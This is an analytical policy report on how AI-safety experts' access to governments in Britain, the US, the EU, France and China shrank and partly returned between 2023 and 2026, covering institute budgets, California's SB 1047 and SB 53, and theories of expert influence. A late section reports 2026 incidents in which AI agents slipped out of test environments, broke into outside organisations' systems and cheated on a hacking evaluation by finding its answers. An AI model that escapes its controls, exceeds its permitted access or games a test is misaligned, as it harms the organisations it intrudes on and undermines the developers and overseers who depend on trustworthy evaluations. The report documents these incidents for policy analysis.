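British figures are firmer from April 2025, when the technology department, DSIT, allocated the institute £66 million for the financial year to March 2026. That October, DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year for the next four years "to maintain current operations". This was 9% less per year than in 2025/26, before adjusting for inflation. The same plan raised the yearly budget of ARIA, an agency for high-risk research, from £220 million to £400 million over those four years.

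In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in an article carried by ABC News, that the US center's $10 million a year was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. This fits the £60 million plan. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives £120 million as $161 million, and at that rate £60 million is about $80 million. Britain's lead in annual funding grew from about five to one to eight to one, partly because the dollar had weakened. The published ratios misleadingly show it shrinking from ten to one to eight to one.

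The 2023 mistake would be easy to repeat, because ministers promised the institute an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) without saying over how many years. If they spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's total budget would be £100 million a year, about 13 times the American center's current budget.

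Congress may narrow the gap. The House bill to establish the center in law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to approve the money separately. According to Roll Call, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, which is more than Britain had planned to spend before its October increase. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

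A dash in the table marks a missing figure. British financial years start in April and American ones in October. Canada, Japan and Singapore have smaller institutes, which the table omits for lack of comparable yearly figures.

| Body and year | Money | Technical staff | Legal power over developers | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | Part of the £100m total | One frontier AI researcher in June | None | Promised by three companies |
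| UK, 2024 | About £50m | — | None | At least three models tested before release by January 2025 |
| UK, 2025 | £66m | Over 100 by March 2026 | None | Voluntary agreements with the major developers |
| UK, 2026 | £60m, before the October increase | Over 100 | None | Voluntary |
| US, 2023 | — | — | None of its own; Biden's order created a reporting duty | None |
| US, 2024 | About $13m, going by TIME's ratio | — | None of its own; reporting duty in force | Voluntary agreements with two companies from August |
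| US, 2025 | — | — | None; reporting duty ended in January | Voluntary |
| US, 2026 | Up to $10m | — | None | Voluntary |
| EU AI Office, 2024 | — | — | None yet over general-purpose models | — |
| EU AI Office, 2025 | — | — | Duties on developers from August, without enforcement | — |
| EU AI Office, 2026 | — | — | Can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines from August | Disputed for models still in testing |

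British staffing has grown most clearly, from one frontier AI researcher in June 2023 to more than 100 technical staff in the accounts DSIT (2026) published in July. Beaumont (2025) reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. The American center has lost staff, and the House bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. Obernolte also offered, then withdrew, an amendment to remove the cap.

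### Did safety get a larger share of AI spending?

Britain's spending on the institute rose from about £50 million a year to £60 million or more, but other AI spending probably rose faster. PublicTechnology (2023) reported that the government had spent £2.5 billion on AI over the previous decade, an average of £250 million a year. The institute's early budget was about a fifth of that average, but its share of 2023 spending was probably smaller because spending on AI had been growing.

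Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government's 2025 settlement included £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The institute's £240 million was 12% of this, while a new Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British companies, could receive up to £500 million. The UK government announced that UKRI, the main public research funder, had separately committed £1.6 billion to AI over the same four years. If none of that money overlaps with the £2 billion, the institute's share of the combined total is below 7%. Its share of the department's research budget falls from about 0.48% in 2025/26 to an average of 0.41% over the next four years.

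The Budget of October 2026 went the other way. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, counted more than £700 million for AI, of which the institute's £120 million is about 17%. The chancellor, John Healey, also gave:

- £165 million to biosecurity
- £70 million to a center that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million to a "cyber shield"
- £40 million to a unit for dealing with rogue AI agents
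- £24 million to cybersecurity in public services

With the institute's money, this makes £479 million, about two-thirds of the package. Most of the rest was for British companies, chip design and skills.

Safety's share of British AI spending probably fell between 2023 and 2025 and then partly recovered, but this depends on what counts as AI spending. In June 2026 a minister described a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Counting all of it as new money would cancel most of the recovery. The calculation covers only Britain because comparable totals for the United States and the EU are missing.

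### Inspectors without a law

*FST letter on AI governance*, written after a parliamentary debate in January 2025, says British ministers were committed to "establishing" the institute "as a statutory body". This would have made the institute harder to close, but would not necessarily have given it power over companies. When asked about statutory powers that July, a minister replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point where people use them (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). Another minister, asked in October whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, stressed its commitment to scientific research (Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*).

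The institute's lack of legal status became a practical worry in July 2026, when Burnham's new government broke up DSIT. The institute was a DSIT directorate, so ministers could reorganise it along with the rest of the department. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, asked for reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum. He thought the reorganisation would take a year, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. The institute got its extra money three months later.

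The institute still depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. The minister who described the hardware plan said that developers respected the institute very much and that this was "why it has early access". That may be true, but companies also benefit from the testing. Beaumont, the institute's director, writes that its tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities in the companies' defences against biological misuse. A company that wants such flaws found has a reason to give the institute access, whatever ministers think of the experts' warnings.

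In his October speech, Narayan said that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors in 1833. He argued from this that laws need institutions with the expertise to apply them. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, has over a hundred specialists but no law to enforce.

### A network that dropped "safety" from its name

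At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Computer Weekly reported that the British institute planned to work with its counterparts abroad through a new grants programme, which started with £8.5 million. That November, the Biden administration hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The governments involved wanted their testers to share methods and results because companies sell the same models almost everywhere.

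By December 2025 the group was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont attributes the change to "a shared commitment to rigorous, evidence-driven approaches". Politics probably mattered too, because by then both the British and American members had removed "safety" from their own names.

The new name describes a method rather than an aim. Testers can agree on how to measure a model's skill at hacking without agreeing on how much skill is too much, so the narrower purpose makes it easier for governments with different policies to stay in the network. It also takes the network further from the experts' goal of getting governments to act on such measurements. The network can still be useful to the experts, because a company would find a result harder to dismiss if several governments measured the same dangerous ability in the same way.

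### What each measure misses

Money is a poor guide to the experts' influence because security agencies want much of the same work. DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute*, which explained the new name in February 2025, describes the institute's close collaboration with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. These bodies would probably have wanted tests for weapons and hacking risks even if Hinton and Bengio had never spoken publicly about AI's dangers. But the letter also cites Bengio's international report on the risk of people losing control of AI, so the experts' concerns remained part of the institute's stated purpose.

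Some of the money comes from AI companies. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million in computing, model credits and technical support to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, twice what the government is paying. Some spending also buys attention more than expertise. The Bletchley summit alone cost the department £27.7 million (DSIT, *Response*, 2024), more than half of what the institute cost in an early year.

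Staff numbers have a different weakness, because they lag behind influence. The experts probably had the most influence in Britain between April and November 2023, when their team was still very small. The institute now has over 100 technical staff, but that total does not show how many came from the experts' network and how many from cybersecurity, biology or ordinary software engineering.

Legal powers are harder to win than budgets or staff, but they are imperfect evidence of influence because an official can hold a power and never use it. The EU's AI Office gained the power to fine companies in August 2026 but had announced no fines by early December. The British institute had no legal powers but had tested more than 30 models by then. Looking only at the law would also make Britain appear never to have listened to the experts.

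These measures give different dates for the fall in the experts' influence partly because they change at different speeds. A president can cancel a reporting duty in a day, as Trump did in January 2025, and a vice president can change the tone of a summit with one speech. Budgets change more slowly. British ministers settled the institute's funding for the next four years only months after they had dropped "safety" from its name. Negotiators agreed the EU's enforcement powers in 2023, but the powers took effect more than two and a half years later. A chart of European powers would therefore show influence rising the whole time that Vance, Sacks and many European leaders were turning against the experts' priorities.

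The British institute never had legal powers, and the American one never had much money. Even if governments listened to experts less, the change could not show up as a fall in the British institute's powers or the American institute's budget.

The most useful indicator of the experts' influence is whether a testing body has a mandate to study loss of control and the means to do it. Governments had obvious reasons to study weapons and hacking without the experts' urging, but in 2023 few officials outside the experts' circle were asking whether a model could deceive its operators or copy itself. This indicator therefore comes closest to showing what governments would have decided differently without the experts. By this measure, influence fell in the United States in June 2025, when Lutnick left loss of control out of the center's declared mission. It held steady in Britain and rose in the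 EU with the Code of Practice.

A mandate can still exaggerate the experts' influence if nobody acts on the test results, and mandates became a less reliable indicator after July 2026. Once AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations, security officials had reason to worry about control even if they had never read AI safety writers such as Bostrom. In October the Cabinet Office said that an incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Healey's £40 million unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, may owe more to those incidents than to anything the experts had said since 2023.

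## Why did access shrink?

The experts lost ground in different places at different times, and the dates rule out some simple explanations.

| Place | First clear turn | Had the leadership changed? |
|---|---|---|
| France | November 2023: opposed binding rules for foundation models | No |
| Britain | July 2024: no firm commitment to a frontier AI bill | Yes, that month |
| California | September 2024: veto of a frontier AI bill | No |
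| United States | January 2025: end of Biden's executive order | Yes, that day |
| European Union | Early 2025: withdrawal of a planned directive on liability for AI | No, the Commission kept its president |
| China | None by late 2026 | No |

There are six plausible explanations. From the strongest evidence to the weakest, they are:

1. Elections replaced sympathetic leaders.
2. Competition made caution look expensive.
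3. Companies and investors organised against regulation.
4. The harms the experts had warned about did not occur.
5. Counter-experts made disagreement visible.
6. Officials came to think they understood AI.

### Elections

If elections caused the decline, experts should have lost access where an unsympathetic party took office and kept it elsewhere. Washington fits this almost perfectly, since Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) adds that Biden's officials had led several international efforts, including a United Nations resolution on AI and talks with China in Geneva, and that such efforts lost priority under Trump. Elections explain how quickly the experts lost their posts better than any other cause does.

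Party politics explains much less elsewhere. Emmanuel Macron was president both when France proposed regulating general-purpose AI in 2022 and when it opposed strict rules 18 months later. In California a Democratic governor vetoed a Democrat's bill. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed one of the main state AI laws in 2024 but later supported a federal moratorium on such laws, as Kraus notes. In Canada the Liberals stayed in power, yet only four of the thirty members of the government's AI strategy task force focused on safety, according to a member writing in *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026).

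A partisan explanation fits Britain especially poorly, because Labour had promised stricter rules than the Conservatives. The policy researcher Anton Leicht judged in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (December 2024) that Labour was mostly keeping the Conservatives' commitments on safety. The more visible changes came after Trump took office, and Rachovitsa describes them in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* as alignment with American priorities. Britain and the United States even proposed renaming the international network of safety institutes, but the other members at first refused. The director of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The American election probably affected British policy, but it cannot explain why Starmer's government had no bill ready four months before Trump won.

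### Competition, before and after DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the leading American ones and had cost far less to develop. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost about 17% of its market value in one day. CSET records that Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" and that the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Michelle Donelan had made the same comparison about ChatGPT in 2023 to explain why Britain needed a safety institute, but Andreessen used it to describe a race.

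France, Britain and California had already turned away from caution when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day it came out, so R1 is unlikely to have caused these changes. The rivalry with China was also growing before R1. In autumn 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build more capable AI.

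People also drew different lessons from R1. In *DeepSeek’s rise creates urgency and uncertainty* (2025), the law firm Mintz reported that lawmakers and technology companies wanted tighter controls on chip exports and clearer federal standards for AI, and thought the release called Trump's hands-off approach into question. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw a chance for American and Chinese companies to agree on safety measures. DeepSeek had already signed commitments much like those made in Seoul. In Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek*, Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang disputed claims that R1 proved export controls had failed, saying the controls had not had time to take effect. On 7 February Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) asked whether Britain and the EU could lead on safety now that Washington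 had loosened its restraints on AI, and later that month Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

DeepSeek mostly strengthened a case that people such as David Sacks were already making. The explanation fits more countries if it includes governments' fear of falling behind any rival, not only China. France worried mainly about America's lead. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) found tension between Washington and Brussels at the Paris summit, as well as concern about sluggish economies. Kraus cites an estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power and China 15%. Other countries therefore had reason to fear that precaution would put them further behind. That fear fits France's position in 2023, Starmer's search for growth in 2024 and the EU's loosening of its AI Act in 2025.

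China is the main evidence against the idea that competition shrank experts' access. China's government wanted to catch up at least as much as France's did, yet its safety scientists gained access over the same period. Biden had also tightened chip controls against China while requiring safety reports from American companies. Competition gives governments a motive to set safety aside, but some listened to the experts despite that pressure.

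### Companies, investors and SB 1047

If industry opposition was decisive, the experts should have lost fights over binding laws, which companies have the most reason to oppose, and kept their influence over measures that burdened companies little. The best test is California's Senate Bill 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill.

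The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order, at a cost of more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers would have had to:

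- secure the model against attackers, and be able to shut it down completely, before they began training it
- write a safety protocol, publish it with any secrets removed, and follow it
- test the model before release, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- send the state's attorney general a signed statement of compliance each year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours

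The bill also protected whistleblowers and set up a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the rules. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). For the cheapest model covered, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million. Jeff Alstott had asked the Senate in 2023 for two of the bill's measures, outside checks and a ban on releasing unsafe models, but Biden's order had left them out.

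Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and at least 113 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Three other eminent researchers, Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, opposed it, along with Meta, the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and several trade associations. LeCun feared that liability would stop companies from publishing models for anyone to use. OpenAI also opposed the bill, fifteen months after Altman had recommended licences to the US Senate. So did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress.

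Wiener amended the bill in August to meet some of the objections. He removed a planned regulatory division and the threat of perjury charges, and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". He called the bill "light-touch" (Fortune, 2024). Anthropic had asked for changes, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Most opponents still opposed the bill. The state Senate had passed the original by 32 to 1, but passed the weaker version by only 30 to 9. Leicht expected the opponents to be more effective next time, because they now knew one another and which arguments worked.

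Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

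### What SB 53 kept

Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to lead a study of how California should regulate frontier models. They reported in June 2025. Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, that drew on their advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The study's three leaders welcomed the law as a move towards "trust but verify" (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

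The new California law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, the protection for whistleblowers and the duty to publish and follow a safety plan. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, which is the experts' main fear. Companies must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use only internally.

SB 53 lets a company release a model regardless of its test results. It creates no oversight board and doesn't require audits or the ability to shut a model down. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident by itself only if it kills or injures someone. The highest penalty is $1 million, and the stricter duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic supported the bill, though some industry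 groups opposed it, and an early version passed the state Senate 37 to 0. New York passed a similar law that December. According to Senator McNerney's office, Newsom signed another bill in September 2026 that brings back independent assessment but makes it voluntary.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models. The law he later signed used the same threshold and focused even more on big companies. It differed mainly in that it required less of them, which suggests that industry opposition mattered more than the veto message implies.

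The experts lost most of the binding rules they wanted in California, but legislators still listened to them. Industry also lobbied heavily in Brussels in 2023, when the experts were winning there. Organised opposition therefore explains weak laws better than it explains lost access. In Washington, Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed Vance's Paris speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift", but this praise came after the speech and does not show that business groups caused the change.

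### The harms that had not occurred

The experts may also have gradually lost credibility as the disasters they had warned about failed to arrive, which Leicht called a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect. Policy organisations usually said that any one danger was unlikely, but short meetings and press reports tended to leave this out. Some politicians came away thinking that the danger from AI-designed germs was more urgent than it was. When studies suggested that the models of the time gave limited help with biological weapons, the experts who had stressed that danger lost credibility. Leicht added that rules against future harms impose costs immediately but don't noticeably improve anyone's life.

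The benefits of AI were becoming easier to see. Kraus cites OpenAI's annual revenue of more than $10 billion and Ipsos polls in which optimism about AI products rose ten points in France and Germany between 2022 and 2024, and four points in the United States.

The biological example does not fit the timing, though. In 2025 the evidence of biological risk grew stronger, and Anthropic tightened its safeguards because of it, but the experts' access in Washington kept shrinking. There had been no catastrophe in Britain or China either, yet Britain's testers kept most of their budget. Slow disappointment cannot explain a sudden turn against the experts, though it may have left them with fewer defenders.

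### Counter-experts

Visible disagreement probably doesn't explain why the experts' access shrank, because their access was at its height in November 2023, when the disagreement was already public. LeCun had been rejecting their warnings that year, and that month academic critics in AlgoSoc (2023) attacked the "frontier model" agenda and said the Bletchley summit looked increasingly like "safety washing".

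Governments that wanted the safety experts' advice ignored these critics, but others could appoint critics as advisers instead. France put Yann LeCun on its AI commission, and California Governor Gavin Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li. Li's group still agreed with the safety experts in part, recommending incident reports and more openness about risks.

A comment on a later essay by Leicht cites the American debate over banning nuclear tests as a precedent. Equally qualified scientists disagreed about the value of the 1963 test ban treaty, and their disagreement damaged scientists' reputation as objective advisers, though the Senate still approved the treaty.

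### Did politicians stop feeling ignorant?

That essay, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (17 February 2025), makes the fullest case for the last explanation. Leicht argues that the experts succeeded early on by shaping politicians' first encounters with AI, and Sunak is his main example. In 2023 politicians knew they understood little about AI. The experts were among the few who could explain it, and they gave their warnings along with the explanation. By 2025 politicians knew more about AI, though less than they thought, so they were less interested in neutral briefings.

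Officials had also stopped seeing the experts as neutral. An aide could quickly find out which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, and many Republicans associated AI safety with Biden.

The experts now needed ordinary political strength, and Leicht thinks they had very little. Voters approve of safety rules when pollsters ask, but do not rank them among their priorities. The polls on SB 1047 suggest that even this approval was weak. In a poll for one of the bill's sponsors, 77% of Californians supported safety tests, but in a California Chamber of Commerce poll that mentioned fines for small start-ups, only 28% supported the bill. The movement had been built to persuade elites, and neither party backed it. Republicans punished it for its ties to Democrats, who neither campaigned on AI safety nor did much to defend the American institute. The parties could still make quiet deals, but these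 work best for cheap policies, and many of the experts' proposals were expensive.

The claim about politicians' confidence is hard to test, because Hatz and colleagues stopped surveying local American officials about it in 2023. If knowing more about AI made officials less worried, Britain, which had the most expertise inside government, should have lost interest first. Instead it kept paying its testers to study loss of control. The British institute also changed its name while keeping most of its programme, although Leicht had expected politicians to see through any attempt to relabel safety as security without changing the agenda.

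Briefings could still win support. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a team of three at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back safety measures. No bill followed, which fits Leicht's view that the movement lacked political strength. His point about voters also holds up fairly well. The same post cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

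Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is more hopeful in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, because she thinks political interest comes and goes. She recommends that advocates do three things at once. They should make better arguments to politicians and the public. They should look for policies that reduce risks from AI and also genuinely serve other aims, such as faster vaccine development or better preparation for cyberattacks. And they should draft rules that have no chance of passing today, so that the rules are ready if an incident or a startling new AI ability revives interest.

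Leicht and Whittlestone agree on more than their tone suggests. Leicht had called the safety institutes the main success of the first two years, because they built up expertise and met little organised resistance, and Whittlestone also wants governments to develop that kind of capacity. They differ over how much to expect from an incident. Leicht warns that AI "could go well up until it goes really badly", so the first serious accident might already be a catastrophe. A month later he wrote on his blog, *Threading the Needle*, that nobody was prepared for events big enough to reshape AI policy, though some people thought they were. Whittlestone's plan does not depend on such an event, and drafting rules in advance would waste little effort if none came.

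## Do shocks explain the influence, and did the incidents of 2026 bring it back?

Leicht doubted in 2025 that anyone was prepared for an event big enough to reshape AI policy. In the summer of 2026, companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. These disclosures make it possible to test the prediction that a new shock restores the experts' influence, along with the other four predictions from Haas and Cross.

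| Prediction | Britain | United States | EU | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access rises after a shock | Yes | Partly: some held White House posts from 2021 | Weakly: lobbying began to work in 2021 | No: other people gained access | Partly: official norms date from 2021 |
| Governments choose a group with a shared diagnosis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Partly |
| Influence lasts where members hold official posts | Yes | Partly: testing stayed, the people left | Yes | No test | Probably |
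| Influence falls with certainty or visible disagreement | No | No | No | Partly | No test |
| A new shock restores influence | Partly: money and attention, no new powers | No: officials took up the subject without them | Partly: a panel already in place advised | No sign | Partly: access was already growing |

The cases overlap, so they provide fewer than 25 separate tests. Bengio advised the British taskforce and chaired part of the European Code's drafting, and France helped decide the EU's law. Still, the predictions about whom governments choose and what lasts fit the cases better than the ones about timing.

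France is a hard case for the prediction about shared diagnosis. Its commission mixed economists, company heads, a trade unionist and public researchers, who had no common view of AI's dangers. But Aghion had a well-developed account of how innovation drives growth, and much of the commission's report follows it. Haas allowed that a school of economists might be an epistemic community, so one could argue that the French government also chose a group with a shared diagnosis, in this case about growth. By that standard, though, almost any committee with a strong chair would fit the prediction.

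In the United States, whether influence lasted depended on the kind of official post. Trump's election emptied the White House jobs at once, while testing continued inside a standards agency. Haas's claim probably needs the qualification that influence lasts where no single leader can easily remove the people in the posts or has much reason to.

The prediction about certainty and disagreement fits the events least well. The experts had the most access while LeCun was publicly contradicting them, and Sacks turned against them without feeling certain about superintelligence.

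### Was ChatGPT a crisis?

Neither ChatGPT nor Sputnik did damage that a minister had to answer for, but Sputnik mattered because it made Americans doubt what they knew about Soviet technology. If a shock is any event that makes decision makers doubt their understanding, ChatGPT easily qualifies. But in Haas's theory, officials turn to experts because of such doubt, so the claim that they seek advice after a shock becomes almost true by definition. Testing the claim requires evidence that officials doubted their understanding before they consulted experts.

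That evidence is mixed. Several senators admitted how little they understood, but only at a hearing, which was itself a consultation. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the British government called rules premature. It seems to have developed serious doubts only after the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the visit of the three company heads. The local American officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed had hardly changed their expectations of AI.

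So ChatGPT alone was probably not enough to alarm politicians. It made old warnings believable, and the experts and executives then caused much of the alarm. Haas allows that experts can cause a shock themselves. But if they do, their access results partly from their own campaigning, and the theory explains less than it first appears to.

### Why London and Paris heard opposite advice

Haas's theory explains fairly well why the British and French governments both looked for advisers in 2023, but not why Britain appointed Hogarth to study extreme risks and France appointed Aghion and Bouverot to study growth. The heads of government made those choices, and the questions they wanted answered determined much of the advice they received.

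In Paris, ministers set the commission's aim in advance and hired people who agreed with them. In London, Sunak had funded an AI adoption project in April and changed its purpose by June, so the warnings changed what he wanted before he chose whom to ask. Timing may partly explain the difference. By September, when the French chose their panel, it was well known what the catastrophic-risk experts would recommend, and France had Mistral to protect. A leader who already knows where each group stands can choose advisers more deliberately than one who is hearing the arguments for the first time.

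### Policy windows and fading attention

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon gave experts a smaller role. He interviewed people in and around the American government who worked on health and transport, and concluded that three things develop largely separately: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists are working on, and politics, including elections and the public mood. Policy changes when someone joins all three during a short "window", which a disaster or a new administration can open. The window shuts when attention moves on, the people in office change, or officials feel they have dealt with the problem.

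*Up and Down with Ecology* (Anthony Downs, 1972) describes how public interest in a problem rises and fades. At first only specialists worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that they can solve it. Their interest fades as they gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Downs added that organisations founded during the alarm usually outlive it.

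These accounts differ from Haas's on the EU. Haas would expect officials to become uncertain first and receive proposals afterwards, whereas Kingdon would expect the proposals to exist already. The Future of Life Institute had been pressing for rules on general-purpose systems since 2021, as Kingdon would expect. Kingdon also best explains why the experts lost so much in Washington in January 2025. The people in office had changed, but officials were no more certain about AI than a week earlier, and the public had not suddenly lost interest.

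Kingdon's theory explains Britain in July 2024 less well. A new government with a large majority, a manifesto promise and an outline of the rules it wanted is close to an ideal policy window, yet no bill followed. Ministers' worries about growth can explain this in hindsight, but the theory would not have predicted it. Downs's idea that enthusiasm fades once people see what they would have to give up fits better, although here it was ministers, not voters, who made that judgment.

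Downs's theory otherwise fits 2023 poorly, because the experts mostly persuaded elites and there was no mass alarm to fade. Kingdon's fits the dates best overall. But neither theory explains why a British testing programme and a European code include loss of control, whereas Haas's account of experts in official posts does. The Chinese case mainly tests Haas's account, since Kingdon and Downs were both writing about a democracy with a free press.

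### What happened in the summer of 2026

The second shock is easier to recognise, because AI systems acted on real computers without permission. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on machines it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls and broke into parts of the company's own research systems, then into Hugging Face, mainly to cheat on the test by finding its answers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident", and by late August it was calling it a "warning shot".

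Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

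People disagreed about what the incidents meant. Anthropic considered its own closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, as saying of OpenAI's agent, "It's not gone rogue". He thought it had done what it was asked to do by cheating. His point about motive is reasonable, but the experts had mainly feared that capable systems, malicious or not, would pursue a goal in ways nobody intended and that people would fail to stop them in time. In July that happened on a small scale.

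The 2026 incidents resembled what the experts had predicted much more closely than ChatGPT had, so they should be a favourable test of whether a new shock restores influence. Some experts immediately gained access to a company, though not to a government, when OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate its models' behaviour. The two organisations published their own report.

### Washington's answer

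The Trump administration had decided its approach to AI just before the incidents. A presidential order in the Federal Register (2026), due for publication on 5 June, made it policy to promote AI innovation and security by "working collaboratively with the private sector". The same month, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) announced that security agencies would adopt AI faster while making sure their systems were "steerable, controllable". So one part of government had already returned to the idea of control, as a requirement for military and intelligence tools.

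On 29 September Trump invited company heads to lunch at the White House to sign a voluntary safety pact. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that he called it "almost a constitution" and describes delighted investors and founders at an industry gathering in San Francisco. ABC News reported in November that he had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and that his administration had not said how it would check whether they kept their promises.

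Five days after the lunch, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks among the other members. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Fortune's summary does not list scientists as a separate group.

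The task force did give scientists a role at its first official meeting, on 15 October, when it asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". The last is close to what Lutnick had left out of the US center's mission in June 2025.

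According to a White House account described in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. But Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification. The government would receive regular information from developers, as it had under Biden's order, though nobody has announced a legal duty to provide it. Trump has described the September pact as "morally binding".

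The 120 days began when the force's charter was adopted on 15 October, so they end in mid-February 2027. The force could still recommend binding rules.

### A testing body without a director

The US center is the obvious place to look for signs that the shock restored the experts' influence in Washington, but it had a bad year. In April officials hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. By August the center had stopped publishing its test results, and OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the testers more money and support.

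Some of this happened before July, so the response to the incidents cannot explain all of it, but the incidents did not reverse it either. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the center's staff had recently been told to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics feared that politicians might alter or suppress the center's results to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring it prominence and money. Both could happen, but when a body publishes nothing, outsiders cannot easily know whether anyone has altered its results.

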